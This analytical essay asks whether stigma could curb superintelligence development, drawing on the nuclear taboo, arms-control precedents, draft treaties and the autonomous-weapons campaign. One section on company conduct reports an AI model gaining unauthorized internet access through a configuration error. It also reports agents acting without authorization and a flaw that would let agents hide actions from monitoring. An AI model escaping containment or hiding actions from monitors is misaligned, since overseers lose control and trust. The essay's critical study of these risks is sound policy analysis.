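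Other scholars think surveys cannot settle the question. *Nuclear Shibboleths* accepts that survey research has produced "an impressive, if contested, body of evidence" that moral constraints play a limited role in public attitudes, but calls this research theoretically problematic. Tannenwald described the taboo as existing in the international community as a whole, in its treaties, diplomacy and official habits as well as in individual opinion. If the Pentagon never presents nuclear options to a president, that can restrain him even if most voters would approve of a nuclear strike. The surveys are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that ordinary people find nuclear use unthinkable than against the idea that stigma has influenced governments.

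### How much can a clean record prove?

Scholars study the nuclear taboo in a world where nobody has broken it. An all-out nuclear war might have left no scholars to record the failure, so anyone able to study the taboo would find it unbroken even if the risk of such a war had been high. This is an extreme form of survivorship bias. Scholars would have survived a small nuclear strike in Vietnam, but they would not have listed the taboo among the successful norms.

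A simple calculation shows how little the clean record proves. Suppose that every crisis carries the same risk *p* of nuclear use, and that no crisis affects another. The chance that *n* crises all pass without nuclear use is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest risk compatible with such a record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Crises without nuclear use | Highest compatible risk per crisis |
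|---|---|
| 10 | about 26% |
| 30 | about 9.5% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |

These are upper limits, and the real risk could be far lower. But if the risk were 9.5 percent per crisis, the chance of at least one nuclear attack in ten more crises would be 63 percent. Thirty successes in a row therefore don't rule out a risk that few people would accept.

The record is even less useful for deciding why governments held back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of nuclear use in each crisis is 1 percent if a taboo exists and 5 percent if leaders are merely prudent. The chance of thirty crises without nuclear use would then be 74 percent with a taboo and 21 percent with prudence alone. That favours the taboo by about three and a half to one, which is helpful but easily outweighed by other evidence. The minutes of what Dulles said are better evidence of motive than another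 decade without nuclear use would be.

Real crises also influence one another. By the time of the Vietnam War, crises over Berlin, Laos and Cuba had forced Kennedy's advisers to confront the possibility of nuclear war. After the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link. Each crisis without nuclear use may make the next one safer by strengthening the expectation of restraint. Thirty crises are therefore not thirty independent tests. If they contain only as much information as ten independent ones, the upper limit goes back to about 26 percent.

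The crises also differed greatly in danger. If 25 of the thirty carried no risk and five carried a 20 percent risk each, the chance of getting through them all would still be about one in three. The average risk would be only about 3 percent, which would understate the risk of the next serious confrontation. The advice to count only cases in which the outcome was possible applies here too, since adding minor disputes lowers the calculated limit without providing evidence about the dangerous ones.

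### Using the bomb and building it

The stigma on nuclear weapons applies mainly to their use. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) notes that the taboo does not entirely prohibit governments from acquiring the weapons or openly preparing to use them. The American stockpile grew almost fivefold in the four years when officials first came to see a taboo as an obstacle. In August 1953 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, complained that the government was spending vast sums on weapons it was reluctant to use. He wanted a clearer policy on using them, and the spending continued.

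By the mid-1980s the world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads. It now has about 12,000, held by nine countries. Deterrence gives governments a reason to own weapons they hope never to fire, so a leader can sincerely find nuclear use abhorrent and still consider his own arsenal responsible. The norm looks like a great success if it is judged only by whether the weapons are used, but Cold War production shows little sign that stigma restrained the countries with the largest programmes.

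Campaigners did make an important contribution to the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Tannenwald traced it to a worldwide antinuclear movement, the UN and countries without nuclear weapons. It developed despite long resistance from the American government, which shows that a norm can develop against the wishes of the most powerful state. But the movement had some help from Cold War politics. Dulles blamed the Soviet Union, which then had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, for setting them apart from all other weapons.

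Efforts to keep countries from building nuclear weapons have partly succeeded. Sweden, Switzerland and Australia once assumed that they would acquire them, and none did. Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly all countries have promised not to build them, while the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep theirs pending disarmament. But stigma was only one of the pressures on would-be builders. The treaty came with inspections, and the leading nuclear powers, which had a strong interest in keeping their number small, used security guarantees, export controls and the threat of sanctions to stop others from joining them.

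India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. India's case shows that the disgrace can be brief. Several governments imposed sanctions after its tests in 1998, but in 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology exempted India from their usual trade restrictions, even though it had kept its weapons.

A campaign against building a technology resembles this second, weaker half of the nuclear record. A nuclear attack is a single event that everyone would notice, and a leader can avoid blame by not ordering one. Development consists of many smaller decisions, often secret, by people who can say they are only preparing for what a rival might do. Governments also expect to benefit from owning the result. The taboo on use is therefore good evidence that stigma can attach to a weapon, but much poorer evidence that stigma can stop a powerful government from making one.

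### The treaty without nuclear powers

Campaigners have tried to extend the stigma to possession. In July 2017, 122 governments voted at the UN to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans developing, making, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021. By late September 2025 it had 74 members, and 25 more countries had signed without ratifying.

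No nuclear-armed country took part in negotiating the treaty or has joined it since. No NATO member has joined either, and the Netherlands, the only one to attend the negotiations, voted against the treaty. The United States, Britain and France said on the day it was adopted that they did not intend ever to join.

The treaty's members make up about 38 percent of the countries entitled to join, which is above Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold. But the critical states for a ban on possession are those that have the weapons, because the ban cannot achieve its purpose without them, and none of them has joined. Most members had already given up the right to build nuclear weapons under the 1968 treaty, so they gave up little by joining. South Africa is a more impressive member because it built six bombs and then dismantled them, but it did so more than 25 years before the new treaty existed.

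Supporters of the treaty never expected the nuclear powers to sign quickly. They hoped it would make having nuclear weapons less respectable over time. So far there is little sign of this in the arsenals. China's stockpile roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025, and the other nuclear powers are modernizing theirs. A better early test is whether a government that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons, such as a NATO member, joins the treaty, because it would have to give up something it now values.

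## What has the effort to stigmatize dangerous AI development achieved, and which precedents does it cite?

Some opponents of the race to build ever more powerful AI want the public to regard the work as shameful, and have made their case mainly in essays and online debates. Others want governments to forbid it, mostly for reasons of safety and national security, and have written draft treaties and a petition that tens of thousands of people signed. The usual target of both groups is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, which does not yet exist.

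### The argument for a moral backlash

Advocates of stigma doubt that law alone can stop dangerous AI development. Police and inspectors enforce a ban more willingly if they think the conduct is wrong, and colleagues are more likely to report it. Advocates expect that if the public came to see building superintelligence as evil, many researchers would leave for other well-paid computing jobs. They also expect that investors would avoid AI companies, as some already avoid tobacco and gambling, and that suppliers would fear guilt by association. Treaties would then be easier to agree on.

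In this account, the anger starts with harms that people can already see, such as lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and violent crime, and later extends to the danger of extinction. That last step is uncertain, because someone disgusted by AI-made pornography may want that product banned but not object to a laboratory training a larger model. The company can withdraw the product and continue its research.

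Advocates of shaming researchers acknowledge that scientists in fields that have been under moral attack for decades, such as the study of race differences, tend to be people who can tolerate it. They think AI researchers would give way sooner because they are used to prestige. That may be true of the first to leave, but their departure would change who remains. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of a laboratory's 100 researchers would refuse a project they thought too dangerous. If stigma drives out 30 of those 40, the laboratory loses 30 percent of its staff, and the share who would refuse falls from 40 to 14 percent. The laboratory would probably work more slowly and less carefully.

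Nearly all the precedents that advocates cite are successes. They include the movements against slavery and experiments on live animals, the campaigns for women's and gay rights, and the stigmas on chemical weapons, biological weapons and land mines. Some add human cloning and the nuclear taboo. Advocates mention one reversal, the growing acceptance of cannabis in the United States, which led many states to legalize it. They use it to show that laws depend on stigma, but it doesn't show how often attempts to create a stigma fail.

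Critics in the same debates cite a failed precedent, the militant vegans who denounce meat eaters in countries where most people eat meat. They argue that calling someone evil forces onlookers to choose between accuser and accused, and that an accuser with little support usually loses. They would rather build support first, and then blame company leaders but not their staff. They also point out that the public relies on leading AI scientists to judge whether the danger is real, and that some of those scientists work for the companies the campaign would shame.

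Advocates reply that most people already worry about AI and only need to learn that they are in the majority. This is the reverse of Lake's argument, because it assumes hidden supporters rather than hidden opponents. But polls about worry do not measure blame, since a person can fear AI and still want her own country to build it before a rival does. It would be more useful to ask people whether it is wrong to work for a company that is trying to build superintelligence.

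The precedents also differ in what had happened before governments acted and in what they then forbade.

| Precedent | Harm beforehand | What governments forbade |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery | Centuries of it | Trading and owning people |
| Chemical weapons | Mass use in the First World War | Use, in 1925; making and keeping them, in 1993 |
| Biological weapons | Japanese attacks on China in the 1930s and 1940s | Making and keeping them, in 1972 |
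| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Making them, for most countries, in 1968 |
| Land mines | Decades of civilian injuries | Use, making, keeping and transfer, in 1997 |
| Blinding lasers | Very little | Use and transfer, in 1995 |

In five of the six cases, campaigners could point to many victims. Campaigners against superintelligence cannot wait for the harm they fear most, because they expect few or no survivors, so they have to rely on smaller incidents or on the authority of experts.

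Biological weapons are a weaker precedent than they appear. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. The convention had no inspectors, and much of the work looked like ordinary medical research from outside. AI development is closer to this case than to most of the other bans, since an AI laboratory can also describe dangerous work as harmless. The stigma against biological weapons looks successful if success means treaty signatures or the absence of battlefield use, but a campaign against development also needs to account for secret programmes.

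### The demand for a ban

The most widely signed demand is the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and most scientists agree that it will be safe and controllable. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), an article on whether the law could treat AI systems as persons, puts the number of signatories at about 68,000.

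These conditions make the statement easier to sign, because supporters don't have to think that building superintelligence is wrong in itself. They also create the kind of ambiguity that Bailey found in the whaling moratorium. If a few prominent scientists announced that the safety problem had been solved, signatories who wanted a delay would disagree with those who wanted a permanent taboo about what to do next. The statement does not specify who would decide whether a consensus exists.

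It is also unclear who would be breaking the proposed norm. Jurkovich says a norm needs an actor and a specific action, but "developing superintelligence" is hard to recognize while it is happening. Until it is too late, every company can truthfully say that its next model will fall short of superintelligence, so shaming works badly.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this ambiguity in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban training any new AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10^22. It would also presume that anyone who breaks these limits without authorization is trying to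 build superintelligence, so violators could not defend themselves by claiming a more modest goal.

Governments would enforce the limits through the specialized chips that large-scale training requires. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. The researchers calculate that 16 such chips would need about a week to reach the monitored level and two years to reach the forbidden one. Hobbyists could therefore stay outside the system, but a secret laboratory would progress impractically slowly.

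The limit makes violations easy to identify, but it also forbids work that is already common. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained 50 to 100 models above it by mid-2025. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need, and because better methods let developers get more from the same amount. A campaigner would have to explain why it should now be disgraceful to train a model no larger than one that millions of people use safely.

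The draft depends very little on stigma. The United States and China, both critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, would lead a coalition, inspect each other's facilities and pressure countries that stayed outside, with sanctions if necessary. The researchers estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Stigma might help to create it, but they do not explain how.

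The researchers are more careful about precedent than most advocates. They say an earlier agreement shows that a mechanism is feasible, but not that it will work for AI. They also count as failures the four countries that acquired nuclear weapons despite the Nonproliferation Treaty. Four failures among more than 190 countries is a good record for a treaty that can survive some failures, but it would be a disaster for their agreement, because they think a single superintelligence anywhere could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

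Several of the other treaties the researchers borrow from have ended. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, their precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, required the great naval powers to scrap warships. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. A limit that lasts 14 or 30 years may still be worth having. But the researchers want to delay superintelligence until it is safe, which they think might take decades, so how long such agreements last matters to them as much as whether governments will sign.

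An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also took principles from the Nonproliferation Treaty, as well as from the Chemical Weapons Convention. *From Slaves to Synths* mentions human cloning and biological and chemical weapons as positive examples of "red lines". According to the paper, laws against superintelligence would be morally clear but difficult in practice.

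Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, drew a gloomier lesson from nuclear history in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary published by the British defence institute RUSI. He recalled that before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and went ahead because they found this extraordinarily unlikely. He argued that today's leading AI scientists can offer no such reassurance. He also argued that the world has avoided nuclear disaster since 1945 through statecraft and luck, sometimes by very narrow margins, so he regards the nuclear age as close to a failure.

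Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition of states. He appeals mainly to self-interest, arguing that no government benefits if someone builds a machine that nobody can control. This would persuade a government that believes control is impossible, but one that thinks it could control its own system, or that a rival will go ahead regardless, has a reason to continue. A British ban would have some direct effect because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Britain cannot make the norm succeed without the United States and China.

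Most of these proposals therefore call for a prohibition on grounds of prudence. Browne counts more than 800 prominent signatories of the 2025 statement, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living computer scientist. Finnemore and Sikkink would expect such support while a norm is emerging, but it does not yet amount to adoption by states. Someone who signs because the technology is unsafe may also feel no contempt for the people who build it.

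### What AI companies give as their reasons

If a norm against dangerous AI development exists, we would expect AI companies to make excuses for breaking it. There is a little evidence that they do. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has explained his part in the race by saying it would happen even without him. An arms manufacturer might defend himself the same way. Musk's explanation suggests that he thinks his conduct needs defending, although he could be describing his strategy without embarrassment.

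Other leaders have described the danger without apologizing for their part in it. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at 10 to 25 percent. Such an admission can make a company look responsible, because it implies that people who understand the risk should do the work. The governments Adler-Nissen studied accepted a stigma, denied it or took pride in it, whereas Altman and Amodei agree with their critics about the danger but do not accept that the work is shameful.

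Browne says that company leaders now prefer to "cloud the issue" in the hope of avoiding regulation. If he is right, they have decided that candour is riskier than it used to be. That could be a sign of growing stigma, but a company that fears only new laws would behave the same way.

A company that stops work gives better evidence, provided it says why. The reason might be moral (the work is wrong), legal (a court or regulator could punish it), commercial (customers or investors object) or technical (something is broken). Only a moral reason would be direct evidence of stigma, but a company may hide a moral reason behind one of the others. For example, it may call a delay technical to avoid admitting that its critics were right.

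In September 2026 an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, less than a month later. During the pause, OpenAI cut the training environments off from the internet and had teams of AI agents look for ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed.

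OpenAI gave a technical reason. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, the company described its new offline environments and several layers of isolation, and explained that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. On this account, the problem was the containment, and training could resume once it was stronger. A moral objection to building more capable models would have been just as strong on 1 October as in September.

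OpenAI has still given some of the justifications that norm researchers look for. It explained the pause in public. In a separate and broader review, under way since a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents. The company evidently expected people to blame it for losing control of its models, but a norm against losing control of models is narrower than one against building them. Legal caution could also explain the notices, since the affected organisations might sue.

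The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a separate pilot review earlier in 2026. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Such reviews could strengthen a norm of containment by giving critics specific flaws to criticise. They may also make building more powerful models look more respectable, if companies can show that they passed an inspection.

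A company's refusal to train its next model would be stronger evidence of stigma if the company could safely contain the model, expected to profit from it, and refused because it considered training it wrong. Private minutes would be even better evidence, as they were for Eisenhower and Dulles. An executive's complaint to colleagues that public disgust had ruled out a profitable project would be good evidence that the disgust had some effect.

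### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The nearest precedent is the campaign against autonomous weapons, which can use AI to select and attack targets without human control. Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. Its name was an attempt to stigmatize the weapons. The campaign is the only one in Carpenter's comparison that won full support from the leading advocacy organisations.

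The campaigners quickly got governments to discuss autonomous weapons. Talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps. By 2019 its members had agreed on principles, including that humans must remain responsible for the use of autonomous weapons. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

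The first serious attempt to open treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons failed at a review conference in December 2021. In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible, and listed 40 countries that had called for new international law. China was among the 40, but wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, which would have let it go on developing them.

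States could oppose a ban on killer robots without arguing that machines should be free to kill. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* (2021), Russia did not want to be bound in advance. The United States preferred a non-binding text, which it said would clarify what international law already required. It also proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support. This looks like what Bloomfield calls creative resistance, because states can concede that the problem deserves attention while remaining free to decide what to do about it.

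Campaigners then gained support in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states, about 84 percent of the UN's members, supported another resolution. Such resolutions are not binding, and a government that votes for one may still oppose a treaty.

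António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons to begin by the end of 2026, and early that autumn this seemed possible. In September, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons. The lack of an agreed definition had given opponents an easy reason for delay. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the next review conference open negotiations.

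Guterres addressed that conference by video in November. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that he told delegates "even war has limits" and asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The pope and the Red Cross had also called for binding rules. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries agreed with them, while Russia, the United States and Israel were opposed.

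Much of the resistance was again procedural. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and delegates spent hours on a few words. By Friday evening they had missed their deadline, and The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that they were considering a non-binding deal. They finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

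They agreed to work for two more years on a possible accord, without deciding whether it would be binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to Russia, which blocked formal negotiations. Russia is not solely to blame, because other states also opposed a mandate and the Russian veto meant they did not have to use their own. In 2021 the conference told experts to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures, and in 2026 it again asked them to "elaborate" one.

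People at the conference disagreed about how bad this outcome was. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called it a significant achievement in a divided world, and a diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it "could have been much worse". Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute is concerned with the dangers of AI, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that governments had settled for talking "for the 14th year". Both reactions are reasonable. The number of countries calling for binding rules rose from 40 to about 100 in five years, though the two counts may not have used the same standard, but none of the main opponents agreed to be bound in that time.

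If all of those 100 countries belong to the convention, they are about 78 percent of its 128 members. That is more than twice the one-third share at which Finnemore and Sikkink thought norms tend to tip. A norm cascade may be close among countries that don't make these weapons, but the countries that do are the critical states, and they have held out. Nuclear-armed states have likewise stayed out of the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

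The campaign can still claim some effect. Governments that oppose a treaty talk about legal form and timing, and few openly defend letting a machine decide whom to kill. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists say armed drones able to strike targets on their own have already appeared in some conflicts but are not yet in widespread use. Stigma may be part of the reason, but commanders may also distrust weapons that could hit their own troops. The evidence for stigma will be stronger if governments still hold back once the weapons are reliable.

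Campaigners have considered leaving the convention since at least 2021, when Human Rights Watch pointed to the separate negotiations that produced the bans on land mines and cluster munitions. A treaty among willing countries would put the norm in writing and give campaigners a standard to hold other countries to. It would probably not include Russia, the United States or Israel, and its members could still want the weapons later if a neighbour used them, as the withdrawals from the land mine treaty showed.

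### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, at the same convention's first review conference, its members adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before such weapons came into wide use. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch had campaigned for the ban, and all the main military powers have since joined the protocol. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for "preventing the development of dangerous new technology".

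The protocol is a good precedent for banning the use of a new weapon early, but a poor one for preventing its invention. It forbids governments to use or transfer these lasers, but does not ban developing, testing or keeping them. The United States and China had already developed such lasers by 1995. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the wording does not try to stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident, and their own draft is stricter.

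The consensus rule cannot fully explain the failure over autonomous weapons, because the proposal to ban blinding lasers faced the same rule and succeeded. Governments had less to lose in 1995 because the protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind. Armies could keep the lasers that guide bombs and measure distances, even though these can damage eyes. Soldiers also have cheaper ways to disable an enemy. The horror of deliberate blinding probably helped, but one case cannot show whether governments would have given up a weapon they valued.

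Autonomous weapons are harder to give up because armies expect them to react faster than people and to keep working when an enemy jams the radio link. The military also shares much of the underlying technology with civilian industry, which Stern gives as one reason governments could not agree in 2021 on how far the restrictions should go.

Superintelligence is further from the laser case on both counts. Its developers expect it to be useful for almost everything, and the steps toward it also produce better commercial software. A ban on use, which was enough for lasers, would come too late if the critics are right that nobody could control the finished system. The campaign against superintelligence therefore has to stop people from building something they badly want. The laser protocol did not try to stop anyone from building the weapon, although few armies wanted it.

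## How far should the neglected failures lower hopes for an AI stigma?

Advocates who want to make dangerous AI development shameful mostly cite bans that worked. Including bans that failed makes success look less likely, but how much less depends on what counts as success.

### Fourteen prohibitions and three tests

The table covers fourteen attempts to forbid or limit a weapon. An attempt counts as widely adopted if at least a third of all states formally accepted it, the share at which Finnemore and Sikkink expected norms to reach a tipping point. The producers' column shows whether the weapon's main makers agreed to give it up or limit it. A rule counts as still in force if it binds governments today and they mostly obey it. The nuclear taboo has no row of its own because it developed as an unwritten norm, decades before the 2017 treaty banned the use and possession of nuclear weapons.

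| Prohibition | Widely adopted | Leading producers accepted | Still in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships above a quota (1922) | No | Yes | No, lapsed in 1936 |
| Bombing civilians (1923 draft) | No | No | No |
| Chemical weapons (1925 and 1993) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with violations |
| Sinking merchant ships without warning (1936) | Yes | Yes | No, collapsed in war |
| Spread of nuclear weapons (1968) | Yes | No, five keep theirs | Yes |
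| Biological weapons (1972) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with violations |
| Missile defences (1972) | No | Yes | No, ended in 2002 |
| Intermediate-range missiles (1987) | No | Yes | No, ended in 2019 |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Land mines (1997) | Yes | No | Yes, but five left |
| Supplying small arms to armed groups (2001 proposal) | No | No | No |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | Yes | No | Yes, but one left |
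| Having nuclear weapons (2017) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons (talks since 2014) | No | No | No |

Governments widely adopted eight of the fourteen (57 percent). The leading producers accepted only four of those eight, and three of those four (21 percent of the fourteen) still hold.

The count is lower still for a campaign against development. The laser protocol lets governments make the weapon. The bans on chemical and biological weapons also cover production, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the biological ban on a large scale. That leaves chemical weapons as the only case in the table where the main producers agreed to stop making a weapon, largely did so and are still bound by the ban. The United States and the Soviet Union also gave up intermediate-range missiles, but that treaty ended in 2019.

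Some of these scores are debatable. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, call the Nonproliferation Treaty a tremendous success because nine countries have nuclear weapons, when many people once expected 25 to 30. Counting it as a full success would raise the total from three to four. The 1923 bombing rules also look less hopeless over a longer period, since a 1977 treaty forbade deliberate attacks on civilians.

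The producers' column matters most for AI. Scharre and Lamberth cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that it is hard to call a ban successful if most countries ratify it but the ones that make or use the weapon do not. Land mines are a good example. Human Rights Watch reports that 15 countries outside the treaty make antipersonnel mines or reserve the option to do so. Only five of them appear to be producing or developing mines now: India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea. Poland belonged to the treaty until February 2026. When the five withdrawals began in 2025, Human Rights Watch counted at least 22 member governments, about 13 percent of the membership, that expressed deep concern.

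The 21 percent is not a base rate, because the fourteen cases are not a random sample. They are the ones that scholars and campaigners found worth discussing, and some are well known because they failed. Even if the sample were random, it is so small that the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 5 to 51 percent.

Scharre and Lamberth's own list is longer and much more encouraging. It starts with ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows and has 44 entries, 41 of them with a known outcome. By their labels, 29 of the 41 (71 percent) worked at least in part, six failed, and six were short-lived or later collapsed.

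However, nearly every entry is an agreement that governments reached or a restraint that they practised. Only one, a proposed ban on submarines, is listed as a treaty that governments never ratified. The list is therefore better evidence of how often agreements hold than of how often campaigns achieve them. If one serious proposal in five led to an agreement (an invented figure) and 71 percent of agreements worked, about 14 percent of serious proposals would succeed.

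The list also includes bans on weapons on the moon, in Antarctica and on the seabed, where few governments wanted to put any. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that arms control is the exception and that many of its successes concern weapons of little military use. They also counted the limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals as successful in 2022, but the last of those treaties expired in February 2026.

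### What AI has in common with the failures

Scharre and Lamberth report that Crootof and another legal scholar, Sean Watts, think a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important influence on whether governments will restrict it. The table is consistent with this. Armies could manage without gas or blinding lasers, but navies at war were unwilling to give up surprise attacks by submarine.

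Advanced AI is valuable to companies as well as armies, which makes it harder to give up than most weapons. The essay *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that regulation can stop one technology without ruining society. A reader objected that nuclear power is a poor precedent because of AI's commercial value. A company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably recover its costs a few years later, so politicians will find it harder to support strict rules.

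Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compared AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions, including strategic value, prestige and how easily inspectors can detect a violation. AI came out worst on all eight. This is a preliminary working paper that he wrote with help from AI systems, and some of the scores are doubtful. For example, he says entering the field is cheap, but also that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

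Dasdan is probably right that leading the field brings prestige. But this is a weaker objection than the economic one, because a stigma campaign tries to take that prestige away. Some practices that later became shameful were once admired.

Dual use, meaning that the same technology serves civilian and military purposes, does not always prevent a ban either. Chemical factories make fertilizer and medicine, yet governments banned chemical weapons. Scharre and Lamberth point out that nineteenth-century governments could not have agreed to fight without industrial technology, but they did agree to limit particular products of it, such as exploding bullets. Similarly, a ban on all AI would be hopeless, because nobody could say where AI begins, but governments might agree on narrower rules.

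A ban on superintelligence would be hard to keep narrow in practice. The opening article of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids developing superintelligence and also anything that would "materially advance" toward it, because it is uncertain when further progress would produce superintelligence.

Scharre and Lamberth also found that complete bans on a weapon have generally lasted better than rules that allow it in some circumstances. This favours a simple prohibition. But governments are more willing to accept a complete ban when they do not need the weapon, so the simplicity of the rule may explain only part of the difference.

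Experts disagree most about verification. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain why arms control is rare. An inspection that can prove a country is obeying a treaty may also expose military secrets. Agreements work best when inspectors can easily tell the weapon from civilian technology and when it is not built into the rest of the armed forces. AI meets neither condition, and *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that controlling AI in general is unlikely to work. It gives a treaty limited to superintelligence a better chance because governments would risk exposing more secrets to avoid so great a danger, though this depends on whether they believe in the danger.

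*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the problem to biological weapons, whose treaty has no inspectors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more optimistic about one kind of rule, arguing that outsiders could check limits on training that needs very large numbers of specialized chips. The nuclear powers gained experience with such checks over more than fifty years and a dozen agreements. Outside the nuclear field, only two major arms agreements since the Second World War have required verification, and governments have since abandoned one of them, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

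Opponents of an AI norm would include some of the world's most powerful governments and companies. In the small arms talks, one determined government could block a proposal. An AI agreement might not need consensus at the UN, but it would need the United States and China, so either could still block it if the negotiations moved elsewhere.

Campaigners may also have little time. Women's suffrage took 82 years to reach its first twenty countries, and 68 years passed between the treaty against using chemical weapons and the one against making them. If companies built superintelligence within a decade, a norm that spread that slowly would arrive much too late. But norms can spread faster. The land mine campaign got its treaty about five years after it formed, though it never persuaded the largest military powers to join.

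A long list of bad signs can be misleading, because some successful norms had them too. The 1925 protocol on gas had no inspectors, and chemistry was as dual-use then as it is now. AI's great value most clearly distinguishes it from the weapons that governments have agreed to stop making, so that value should count for more than the other features combined.

### What AI has in its favour

Few companies can train the most capable models, and they depend on chips from even fewer manufacturers. Scharre and Lamberth found that arms control becomes easier when fewer countries have to cooperate, which helps explain why the United States and the Soviet Union reached so many agreements despite their hostility. They expected military AI to spread too widely for this to help. That may be true of image recognition or maintenance software but less true of the largest training projects, at least while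 those remain expensive.

Governments also have no superintelligence to give up. Armies resist giving up weapons they have trained with for years, and Scharre and Lamberth note that early bans avoid some of this resistance. But nobody knows how useful superintelligence would be, and a government that expects it to be decisive may refuse to rule it out.

Altman, Amodei and prominent scientists have expressed alarm about their own field, which is more unusual. The navies that built submarines did not call them a threat to civilization. Such warnings give campaigners expert support that would otherwise be hard to get, but the people giving them may not stop developing AI.

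### Technologies that nobody built

There may also be a bias in the opposite direction. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people overlook technologies that governments or companies chose not to build. Everyone can see the weapons that remain after a treaty fails, but an abandoned project may leave little record. Historians may also assume that the project was never practical, even if its backers stopped for moral reasons. As a result, observers underestimate how common restraint is.

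This is a good objection to the table of fourteen prohibitions, which leaves out restraint without a treaty. Scharre and Lamberth give examples of such restraint. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that British and French soldiers were torturing and killing men they caught with it. The United States and the Soviet Union later held back on neutron bombs without a formal agreement.

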